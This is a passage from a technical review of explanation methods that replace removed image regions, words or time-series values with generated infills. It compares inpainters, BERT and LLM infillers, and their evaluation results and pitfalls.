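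The inpainter did badly at locating objects. When Chang and colleagues fitted the smallest box around each map's important pixels, the box missed the object in 57.0% of 50,000 photographs, compared with 51.6% for FIDO with a blur. A box placed in the centre of every image missed in 46.9%. They argue that their maps mark only the few pixels the classifier needs, whereas the hand-drawn boxes cover the whole object.

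They prefer the saliency metric, which crops the image to the box around the map, enlarges the crop and classifies it:

$$\log\big(\max(a, 0.05)\big) - \log p$$

Here $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the classifier's probability for the class when given the crop. Lower scores are better, and small crops that the classifier still recognises get lower scores. FIDO scored −0.021 with CA-GAN and 0.766 with a blur. The hand-drawn boxes scored 0.392, worse than FIDO with CA-GAN.

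### Adding an inpainter to existing methods

FIDO changed both the search and the filler. To isolate the filler's effect, Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter called DeepFill to three existing methods.

**Sliding-patch occlusion** covers one square of the image at a time with grey and records the drop in probability. Agarwal and Nguyen instead filled each square with an inpainter. They used 29 × 29-pixel squares at 66 × 66 positions, which requires 4,356 fills per image.

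**LIME** divides the image into about 50 patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It greys out random sets of them 1,000 times and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present. The new version inpaints each set instead of greying it out, and is otherwise the same.

**Meaningful perturbation**, a 2017 method by Fong and Vedaldi, searches for the smallest region that destroys the prediction when blurred. Replacing the blur with an inpainter brought no improvement. Agarwal and Nguyen thought the method's extra penalties were interfering, so they wrote a simpler version called MP2. It starts with nothing removed and repeatedly adds the two mask pixels with the largest gradients until the probability falls to chance. They compared MP2 using a blur with MP2 using the inpainter.

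Grey filler can mislead the first two methods because the classifier reacts to the grey itself. In one photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with a grey square reduced the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When LIME greyed out much of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. Across 200 images, the classifier labelled about a fifth of LIME's greyed images as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a kind of mushroom. Its predictions for inpainted images were spread almost evenly across the classes.

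### Removing 1,000 birds

Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well four filling methods remove an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes with each method, and measured how often a classifier still named the right species.

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainter | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The blur fails to remove the bird. In a separate set of 2,000 photographs, blurring the entire image still left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32.

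Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a filler. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it leaves a bird-shaped patch that wouldn't appear in a real photograph. The classifier may fail because the noise confuses it, not because the noise removed the bird more completely. A filler that ruined the whole image would lower accuracy even further. Noise also ranked first on two measures of how different the filled image looked from the original, so those measures don't solve the problem.

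Even a perfect filler would not necessarily score zero, because the habitat remains visible and some species can be guessed from it. The experiment is good evidence against blurring, but the case for inpainting over noise depends on inpainting's more realistic images.

### Where inpainting helped and where it didn't

Agarwal and Nguyen then compared the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Localisation error is again the share of images in which a box drawn from the map misses the object. The deletion score is the average probability of the class as the highest-scoring pixels are turned grey batch by batch. Lower is better for both.

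| Method | Localisation error, original | Localisation error, inpainter | Deletion score, original | Deletion score, inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The deletion results are more convincing than the localisation results. All three methods improved on the deletion test, both on these images and on 2,000 photographs of places, even though the test replaced pixels with grey, which gave the inpainted versions no obvious advantage. The localisation gains are small. MP2 improved by about 7 images out of 2,000, and the sliding patch with an inpainter did about as well as drawing the box around the whole image.

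FIDO had a localisation error of 27.9% in this comparison, half the figure its developers, Chang and colleagues, reported. They always used a cut-off of 0.5, while Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best cut-off for each method on separate images. Localisation results can evidently depend heavily on such choices.

MP2 with the inpainter beat FIDO on both measures. Agarwal and Nguyen credit the deletion objective, because their inpainter could replace an object with background but couldn't generate a believable background around a lone object. That may be part of the reason, but MP2 also beat FIDO on both measures when it used only a blur.

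On the saliency metric, the inpainter improved the sliding patch and MP2 but made little difference to LIME.

Agarwal and Nguyen also checked whether maps stayed the same when they changed settings that shouldn't matter. With 150 superpixels, inpainting raised the similarity between LIME maps from different random samples from 0.16 to 0.37, where 1 means identical. But it lowered the rank correlation between sliding-patch maps made with different patch sizes from 0.40 to 0.32, though both figures varied widely between images. LIME was also more stable without the inpainter on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, which they attribute to the kinds of image DeepFill can complete.

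### A newer inpainter and wider masks

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) introduces LILI, a version of LIME that uses a newer inpainter, LaMa. LaMa is small by current standards, with 27 million parameters, but each of its layers can use information from the whole image, which makes it better at filling large holes.

Superpixels rarely follow an object's edge exactly, so a mask can leave a sliver of the object visible. LaMa is a good enough inpainter to rebuild the object from that sliver. In a photograph of three rose hips, it drew the masked rose hips back in. LILI therefore widens each mask by a few pixels. With an 8-pixel margin, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

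Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard image network computes for two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. The distance from 10,000 real photographs was 6.7 for LILI's images, 30.5 for ordinary LIME and 56.5 for LIME with DeepFill. The last figure is surprising, since DeepFill was meant to make the images more realistic than grey ones. FID doesn't measure whether objects were removed, so an inpainter that put every object back perfectly would have an excellent score but be useless for explanation.

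Lindl and colleagues tested the explanations on 100 photographs. The average saliency score (lower is better) was −1.82 for LILI with a 3-pixel margin, −1.74 for the best DeepFill version and −1.63 for ordinary LIME. With an 8-pixel margin, LILI scored −1.69, slightly worse than DeepFill with the same margin. These differences show at most a modest gain because they are small compared with the variation between images. The middle half of the scores spans more than 1.

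Ordinary LIME was the most stable. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times per image and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed. Agreement was 0.89 for LIME, 0.85 for LILI and 0.72 for LIME with DeepFill. This contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen, who found that DeepFill made LIME more stable, but the studies used different classifiers, similarity measures and numbers of samples. Agarwal and Nguyen drew only 500 samples for their stability test, half of LIME's usual number, which may have exposed more of the randomness in grey-filled maps.

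Lindl and colleagues plausibly suggest that LILI is less stable because an inpainter's fill for a superpixel depends on which other superpixels are missing, whereas grey filler is always the same. LIME's linear model can't represent that dependence, so it appears as noise.

### Removing whole objects with diffusion models

Diffusion inpainters start from noise in the masked region and turn it into an image over many steps. They produce more convincing fills than LaMa on many images but take much longer, so recent studies mostly use them to remove a few whole objects from each image.

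Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, explained a model that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. They compared four inpainters by eye and chose Stable Diffusion, because LaMa and a newer model, FLUX.1, often left unrealistic or incomplete fills. When Stable Diffusion replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of 44 images. The team concluded that the detector relies on the seals' shape and not on the background. The detector still found seals in 94% of images in which they had been pasted onto other backgrounds, which is good evidence that it does not rely on the background. But the claim about shape goes too far, because removing a seal also removes its colour and texture.

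In the same study, two attempts to replace seals with boats looked alike, but the detector found no seal in one and reported a seal with 0.45 confidence in the other. *What Do They See?* (2026), which uses Google's Gemini to remove objects from driving scenes, argues that realistic fills let researchers interpret a changed output as a response to the missing object rather than to rendering errors. The boat edits suggest that a fill that looks realistic to people doesn't guarantee that this interpretation is correct.

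In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used Nano Banana 2, a Google image model, to remove objects from 307 photographs. They wanted to see which removals most changed the descriptions written by 19 vision-language models and by people. As precautions, they excluded objects covering more than 30% of the image and had people check that each object was gone.

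Nano Banana 2 can also change pixels outside the mask. When it removed a television with pink lighting, it also removed the pink glow on the wall. This is realistic, but the measured effect then includes both the television and its glow. Wen and colleagues measured these outside changes and found that they couldn't explain the main result, that models respond more than people do to an object's size. They also repeated the experiment with an older inpainter of a different type, which left more visible traces, but the main findings held. Repeating an analysis with a second inpainter is one of the best available checks, because two unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

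### Fills steered by the classifier

In all the methods so far, the inpainter fills a given masked region without using the classifier's output. Estimating the effect of removal requires this independence, because $v(S)$ is the classifier's average output over plausible fills, regardless of the output each fill produces.

A counterfactual explanation looks for a change to the input that would alter the prediction, so it favours fills that have this effect. Suppose 95% of the plausible fills for a region give the original class a probability of 0.9, and the other 5% give it 0.1. The average probability after removing the region is 0.86, so the region hardly matters on average. A counterfactual search would return one of the rare fills that give 0.1. Both results are correct, but treating the 0.1 as an estimate of the effect of removal would make the region look decisive.

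Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, confine the search to a chosen region. They object that earlier methods changed too much at once. To turn a jay into a bulbul, one method altered the bird's head, its feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had mattered. Their method, RCSB, draws an image $x$ from

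$$p\big(x \mid f \text{ predicts } y,\; x = x^* \text{ outside } R\big)$$

where $x^*$ is the original image, $R$ the region and $y$ the target class. The user can draw the region, take it from an object-segmentation model, or let an attribution method pick the highest-scoring squares of the image. RCSB then works as follows:

1. Mix the region's original content with noise, which preserves some of its structure.
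2. Let the generator predict what the finished image will look like.
3. Run the classifier on this prediction and find the direction that makes the target class more probable.
4. Smooth and rescale that direction, then move the unfinished image along it.
5. Take one step towards the finished image and return to step 2, for 100 steps in total.

Step 2 matters because the classifier has never seen half-noisy images, and its gradients on them are a poor guide.

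With regions covering 10% of the image, RCSB changed the prediction in 94.7% of cases for zebras and sorrel horses, and in every case for cheetahs and cougars and for two breeds of cat. But it also changed 88% to 97% of predictions when the regions were random shapes covering 10–20% of the image. A successful counterfactual therefore doesn't show that the region was important to the original prediction. Sobieski and colleagues are right that the new content caused the change, since nothing else differs, but testing whether the original content caused the original prediction requires removing that content.

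A model other than the one being explained can also steer the infilling. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) labels which parts of an image matter for answering a question about it. A separate judge model lists items that would make the correct answer false, and Stable Diffusion paints them in. These fills are also counterfactuals, although the inpainter doesn't use the gradients of the model that answers the question.

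Pushing an image towards a class can work against keeping it realistic. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, measure this conflict at each step as the angle between the classifier's push $u$ and the generator's own direction $v$. They split $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it. If the first part points against the generator, they reduce it by the fraction

$$\beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

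A cosine of −0.1 reduces the opposing part by a fifth, and a cosine of −0.5 or lower removes it. In a test that added or removed smiles in portraits, keeping all of the opposing part gave an FID of 4.47 and changed 99.7% of predictions. Always removing it gave 3.66 and 95.6%. The graded rule gave 2.18 and 99.6%, so it made the images more realistic while changing almost as many predictions as keeping the opposing part did.

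CLEAR is 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest earlier method in its speed comparison. How CLEAR compares with RCSB depends on how much of the image each method may change. Zeng and colleagues compare CLEAR, which edits up to about 30% of an ImageNet photograph, with RCSB restricted to 10%. Sobieski and colleagues also reported RCSB's results at 30%, which make a fairer comparison. The table gives FID.

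| Classes | RCSB, 10% | RCSB, 30% | CLEAR, about 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 8.0 | 13.0 | 24.3 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 17.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 23.0 | 41.1 | 26.7 |

RCSB has the lower FID for all three pairs at 10%, but CLEAR does better on two of them when the areas are similar. CLEAR chooses its region again at every step, so RCSB is better for testing one particular part of an image.

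### Choices in practice

**Inpainter and training data.** Sobieski and colleagues recommend a generator trained on the same data as the classifier. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 5 billion images and an ImageNet classifier on about 1 million, so the generator may add details that are absent from the classifier's training data. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also notes that Stable Diffusion can't depict some of ImageNet's finer classes. For removal, the fills should resemble the images on which the classifier will be used, which may differ from its training data.

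The seal photographs showed that no inpainter is best for every kind of image, so it makes sense to compare a few on a sample first. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared three object-removal models by having people rate 100 edited frames on whether the object was gone, whether its visual effects were too, and whether the rest of the frame was intact.

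Conditional removal calls for an average over fills, but most of these studies use one fill per mask. A feed-forward inpainter such as LaMa always returns the same fill for the same mask, so in effect it provides a baseline that adapts to the surroundings. LIME partly makes up for this because it removes each superpixel under many different masks. When a study removes an object only once, averaging several fills from a diffusion model is much safer. If the detector's confidence were either 0 or 0.45, as in the boat example, with equal probability, the average of ten fills would have a standard error of about 0.07.

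A mask that is too tight lets the inpainter rebuild the object, while one that is too wide also removes neighbouring objects and attributes their effect to the masked one. Lindl and colleagues got their best saliency score with a 3-pixel margin, but the rose hips disappeared with an 8-pixel one. The simplest check is to look at a few dozen fills and widen the margin until the objects stop reappearing. Shadows and reflections need their own masks.

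**Cost per image.** The times below come from different hardware, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Work per explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with mean colours | About 1,000 filled images | 4.4 seconds |
| LIME with DeepFill | About 1,000 filled images | 9 seconds |
| LILI | About 1,000 filled images | 12 seconds |
| FIDO | 300 batches of filled images | 1 minute |
| Stable Diffusion, removing seals | 1 filled image | 3 to 4.5 seconds |

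Stable Diffusion would take 50 minutes to fill LIME's 1,000 images at 3 seconds each. A small inpainter is therefore the practical choice for a detailed map, and a diffusion model for testing a handful of objects. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), which looks for hidden patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to, instead bases the choice on resolution. It uses Stable Diffusion for large images and a faster method for small ones, where diffusion adds time but little useful context.

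## Replacing words with a language model's predictions

A masked language model is trained on sentences with some words hidden, and it learns to give every entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling each gap. BERT, the best-known model of this kind, can therefore fill in a missing word without further training.

The usual alternatives are to delete the word or put a meaningless token in its place. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what can go wrong. A classifier gave the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, a fall of 2.5 bits in log-odds, so the comma appears to be strong evidence that the reviewer liked the film.

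### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues' method, input marginalization, scores one word at a time:

1. Hide the word behind a mask token and run BERT to get a probability for each of its 30,522 vocabulary entries.
2. Put each candidate into the sentence and run the classifier.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the candidate's probability.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

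The average in step 3 is

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{w} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i},\, w)$$

where $c$ is the class, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, and $w$ runs over the candidates. This is prediction difference analysis with a language model in place of the Gaussian, and the score is again the weight of evidence.

For a 20-word sentence, step 2 would need over 600,000 classifier runs, compared with 20 for deleting each word in turn. Kim and colleagues therefore drop every candidate whose probability is below a cut-off and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. They measured how well the resulting scores correlated with those from the full vocabulary.

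| Candidates kept | Average number per word | Correlation with full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 100 most probable | 100 | 0.9823 |

They chose a cut-off of 0.00001, which still requires about 15,800 runs for the 20-word sentence. A cut-off of 0.001 looks like a better trade-off for most purposes. It also performs better than a fixed list of 100 candidates, with a third of the work, because it keeps many candidates where many words could fit and few where only one or two could.

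### Sampling the replacements

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) estimates the same average by sampling. Its method, occlusion with language modelling (OLM), draws 100 replacements for each word from BERT, averages the classifier's outputs, and subtracts the average from the probability for the original text. The score is a difference in probability, so it lies between −1 and 1, and a word's scores for all the classes sum to zero.

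Sampling takes at most 100 classifier runs per word, and fewer when BERT proposes the same replacement repeatedly, but it adds some noise. If half the replacements give a probability of 0.95 and half give 0.05, the average of 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.045. A replacement with a probability of 0.002 would appear in only about one in five sets of 100 draws, whereas input marginalization always counts it.

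Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs across replacements. This measures how much the output can vary at that position and doesn't depend on the original word. When a word has a low score and a high standard deviation, it affects the output about as much as a typical replacement would, but some other words would change the output considerably.

### One word, three scores

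Both methods let the language model put the original word back, and the score depends heavily on how often it does. In an invented example, a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative when it contains the word "tedious", and 0.05 with any other word in its place. The table shows the result for three language models, which could equally be three contexts that make the word more or less predictable.

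| Original word restored | Average output | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 0.32 | 0.63 | 5.3 bits |
| 90% of the time | 0.86 | 0.09 | 1.6 bits |
| 99% of the time | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.3 bits |

"Tedious" looks decisive in the first row and irrelevant in the last, even though the classifier is the same throughout and changing the word would reverse its prediction every time. Using log-odds reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

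### What the two papers measured

Kim and colleagues trained three classifiers on SST-2, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, and one on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In their main test, they replaced the highest-scoring words in 700 reviews one by one with BERT's suggestions, up to 20% of each review, and measured the average probability of the predicted class across these replacements. As in the deletion tests on images, lower is better. Input marginalization scored 0.497, an unknown-word token 0.517 and the padding token 0.528.

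SST-2 also labels individual words as positive, neutral or negative. In 100 reviews, input marginalization placed 72% of the positive words among its ten highest scores, compared with 64% when replacing words with the padding token. Random scoring would place about half of them there, because these reviews average about 20 tokens. In 500 explanations, neutral words received an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding.

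That last result may reflect BERT as much as the classifier. Many neutral words are easy to predict, and an easily predicted word gets a low score however the classifier uses it. The same doubt applies to another experiment, in which BERT was trained further on film reviews. The scores of "film" and "movie" fell from 0.256 and 0.631 to 0.007 and 0.321. Kim and colleagues counted this as an improvement, but the extra training makes "film" easier to predict, so its score would tend to fall even for a classifier that relied on it.

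There was no comparable test of accuracy for SNLI. Kim and colleagues report that words in the hypothesis scored twice as high as words in the premise, and suggest that the classifier learned to focus on hypotheses because the dataset reuses its premises.

Harbecke and Alt asked only whether their scores differ from those of simpler methods. They explained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and correlated their scores with the other methods' scores within each sentence.

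| Task | Correlation with deleting the word | Correlation with an unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

So the choice of filler matters a good deal. The correlations can't show which scores are better, and Harbecke and Alt don't claim otherwise.

### The Double Trouble critique

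In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested whether input marginalization's advantage would hold up in a fairer comparison. They suspected that the main test was unfair because BERT supplied the replacement words for both the explanation and the evaluation. The original comparison had also left out the simplest method, deleting the word and closing the gap. They ran the test twice, once replacing the top words with BERT's suggestions and once deleting them.

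| Data | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT's suggestions | **0.492** | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.473 | **0.424** |
| e-SNLI | BERT's suggestions | **0.282** | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | **0.251** |

Lower scores are better. e-SNLI is SNLI with added human explanations. Each method gets the best score when the test removes words the way that method does. So neither the original result nor the other two rows, where input marginalization scores worse, can establish which method is more accurate.

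Pham and colleagues then ran tests without this bias. In one, they removed each review's top-scoring words from the training and test data and trained new classifiers on the rest. If the scores are good, the new classifiers should do badly. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when deletion scores chose the words and to 76.2% when input marginalization scores did, a significant difference. The other five comparisons, with more words removed or with BERT filling the gaps, showed no significant difference. One significant result in six is weak evidence that deletion is better, and there is no sign that input marginalization is better.

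Deletion also better matched the words people had highlighted as important. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.534 against 0.519 on film reviews, and 0.232 against 0.093 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 300 tokens. The MultiRC gap probably exaggerates the difference, because people had highlighted whole sentences, so every predictable "the" and "of" left out lowered a method's score. Human highlights also show which words people find important, and a classifier may use others.

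A third test replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random numbers, which should completely change any explanation of the classifier. On SST-2, the attribution scores of 71% of the words changed sign under deletion, compared with 62% under input marginalization.

Pham and colleagues used only BERT's ten most probable candidates to save time, which weakens the critique. Their version performed about the same as the original on both forms of the main test, but the two versions' scores had an average correlation of only 0.72. Some of the word-level results might differ with more candidates.

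### Why infilling gained so little

Pham and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so there wasn't much of an off-manifold problem for BERT to fix. Replacing the word with BERT's suggestion instead of deleting it reduced the drop by 1.3 points on film reviews, 0.9 on MultiRC and 0.1 on e-SNLI.

The second problem is that BERT often restores the removed word when that word is predictable. Its top prediction was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, and these correct predictions had an average probability above 0.8. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT restores "hot" with probability 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963, because each word can be predicted from the other two. People had marked these words as important,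 but the words' scores stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier three times.

They add that a word the language model restores with probability 0.81 can't score above 0.19. This is true of differences in probability, which Harbecke and Alt use, but not of log-odds. If a classifier gives 0.99 with the word and 0 with every alternative, the word scores 4.6 bits in log-odds. But "hot" could score at most 0.04 bits in that situation, so the objection holds for the most predictable words on either scale.

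One fix is to leave the original word out of the average, which would give "tedious" a score of 0.90 in all three rows of the invented example. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining candidates for a word like "hot" are all very improbable, so the classifier would again receive unnatural text. Their objection is fair for "hot" but weaker for a word that BERT restores 80% of the time, because the other candidates are still reasonable English.

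*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) comes closest to answering this critique, though it was written earlier. It accepts that for some words the language model will restore the original almost every time, and argues that such words added hardly any information. This argument supports being true to the data, and by that standard a near-zero score for "hot" is correct. But the argument doesn't help someone who wants to know which words the classifier responds to. It also fails for the phrase as a whole, because all three words can score near zero even if "hot air balloons" determines the prediction.

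### Removing several words at once

Masking the whole phrase would deal with that case, and Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization may be more useful for phrases than for words. For two words, Kim and colleagues multiply two of BERT's predictions:

$$p(w_i, w_j \mid \text{rest}) = p(w_j \mid \text{rest})\; p(w_i \mid \text{rest},\, w_j)$$

The second factor keeps the pair consistent. If the gap could hold "New York" or "San Francisco", filling each word separately might produce "San York". But 791 candidates per word make more than 600,000 pairs. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024), which uses the scores to train classifiers, replaces several words together but, to reduce computation, does not multiply their probabilities.

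Infilling should help most with methods such as LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. Deleting that many lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Pham and colleagues built a version of LIME that fills each gap with BERT's first choice. In the retraining test on film reviews, accuracy fell to 75.3% when the 20% of words ranked highest by ordinary LIME were deleted, and to 72.2% when the new version ranked the words. The new version also did better in the other settings, but it agreed slightly less with human highlights.

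Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) got a less favourable result in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from film reviews and SNLI pairs, in five ways, and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. When they averaged over a language model's replacements, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method, which was either using a mask token or stopping the classifier from attending to the missing words.

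A perfect infiller shouldn't do worse in this comparison if the classifier's probabilities are right, because conditional removal then gives the best prediction that the remaining words allow. The shortfall therefore points to poor replacements, unreliable classifier probabilities, or both. BERT was trained with only 15% of the words hidden, so Kim and colleagues stopped their test at 20%.

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the classifier on masked copies of its inputs. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. As with any fine-tuned model, the explanation then describes the new classifier rather than the original.

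### Fragments, fixed slots and reversed meanings

BERT's vocabulary includes fragments of words. If the explainer hides only one fragment of a long word, the remaining fragments reveal it, and the explanation understates each fragment's importance. If the explainer hides the whole word, the language model may predict a fragment that isn't a word. Harbecke and Alt treat whole words as units and chose BERT partly because it mostly predicts complete words. The model also fills each gap with exactly one token, so "not bad" can't replace "good".

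Some fills are grammatical but reverse the meaning. In Kim and colleagues' example, replacing the comma with "not" produces "clearly not great fun" and lowers the probability of a positive review to 0.457. BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so the weighting limits its effect on the average to about 0.001, as intended.

The method can mislead when a likely replacement reverses the classifier's prediction. Harbecke explains a classifier that gave "good film, but very glum" a 0.98 probability of being positive. BERT's most frequent replacement for "glum" was "bad", in 26 of 100 draws, and it lowered that probability to 0.003. The method therefore credits "glum" with making the review positive. The score is correct as a comparison with the words that usually appear there, but a reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats "glum" as praise.

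The language model can also correct the error that the classifier is meant to detect. In the CoLA task, the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and a language model tends to predict words that make sentences grammatical. Given "John paid me against the book", it replaces "against" with "for", which corrects the sentence. Among sentences that the classifier judged correctly and confidently, the average word scored 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones. A grammatical sentence may depend just as much on its exact wording, but the language model rarely proposes a word that would make it ungrammatical.

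### Large language models as infillers

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces BERT with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger infiller. For each text, Claude fills 20 different sets of gaps and leaves the other words untouched. Half the fills are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it. A linear model in the style of LIME then scores each word. The test used 150 short texts and BERT classifiers, and measured how often a word that people had highlighted outranked one that they hadn't, where random scores would get 0.5.

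| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, deleting words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP, deleting words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe, free paraphrases by a language model | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report an improvement of up to 135% over LIME, but that figure comes from the grammar task, where LIME did far worse than random. The gains over SHAP or integrated gradients, which uses the classifier's internal gradients, are modest and depend on the language model that fills in the words. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, the result for film reviews dropped to 0.578, below that of integrated gradients.

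A more basic problem is that these scores don't measure the effect of removing words, because the infiller is told which label to aim for. Half the fills are therefore counterfactuals, like the classifier-steered images in the previous section, and their average doesn't estimate $v(S)$. The method also tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so agreement with human highlights could partly reflect which words Claude treats as important. Repeating the explanations with a randomised classifier, as Pham and colleagues did, would show how much of the agreement arises this way.

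The predictable-word problem takes a new form when a language model is asked to change the label. The model often made a fluent substitution that barely changed the meaning, such as "poor" for "terrible", so Mihaila and colleagues' prompt forbids synonyms for the important words. McAleese and Keane (2024) had also found, in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, that texts rewritten by large language models read naturally but often left the classifier's output unchanged.

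### Explaining large language models

Pham and colleagues found that deletion does little harm, but they tested classifiers trained for a single task. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, give reason to doubt that the finding extends to general-purpose models. They compared two versions of Gemma, a small Google language model, one fine-tuned on film reviews and one trained to follow instructions. They edited 10% to 50% of the words in each review and counted an edited review as abnormal if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of real reviews.

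| Edit to the highest-scoring words | Abnormal for the fine-tuned model | Abnormal for the instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Blocking attention to the words | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Replacements from three language models | 0.9% to 2.0% | 1.3% to 10.9% |

These figures are for words chosen by one attribution method, and the share for deletion ranged from 20% to 81% with other methods. Surprising text doesn't necessarily produce a misleading answer, but the case for realistic replacements still looks considerably stronger for instruction-following models than for BERT classifiers.

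Recent work on such models still mostly avoids infilling. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and states that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disagrees in the case of ordinary language models, because they learn to predict the next word and never learn to read any token as missing information. It exempts diffusion language models, which train by filling in masked text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results favour the second position. To explain a model that answers questions about images, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) blocks attention to the missing words and image patches. It leaves out inpainting because the results would depend on the inpainter.

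The predictable-word problem, by contrast, carries over in full, because it comes from the averaging, whatever model is being explained. It is likely to get worse, since BERT restored more of the original words in 300-token passages than in single sentences, and today's prompts are often far longer and infillers far better at predicting words. Anyone who uses infilling on these prompts should report how often the infiller restored the original word alongside each score, so that readers can distinguish a word the model doesn't use from one the infiller could predict from context.

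## Sampling unobserved measurements in time series

Many time-series models make a new prediction each time measurements arrive, so an infiller can often use only the measurements before a gap, unlike a masked language model, which uses the words on both sides. For example, a hospital model might update a patient's risk of death every hour, and a doctor might ask which reading changed the risk at hour 10. A replacement for the hour-10 blood pressure has to fit the patient's earlier readings, but it must not use readings from hour 11. If the pressure collapsed at hour 11, an infiller that used that reading would give the explanation information the model didn't have.

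Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, ran 14 explanation methods on intensive-care records. Several methods that replace or shuffle values produced maps in which later measurements wrongly influenced the scores for an earlier moment.

Simple fillers also break the links between neighbouring time steps. Schlegel and Seidl (2026) note in *What-If Explanations Over Time* that changing one time point may require matching changes at others to keep the pattern realistic. For example, a reading from a random patient inserted into another patient's steady record can look like a sudden crisis.

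### FIT: what a new measurement adds

Feature Importance in Time (FIT), a method from *What went wrong and when?* by Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), scores the measurements that arrive at each step. Take a set $S$ of the new measurements, such as the heart rate alone. FIT works as follows:

1. Train a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step, to predict the distribution of the next measurements from the past.
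2. Keep the past and the observed values in $S$. Draw the other new measurements from the generator's distribution, given both.
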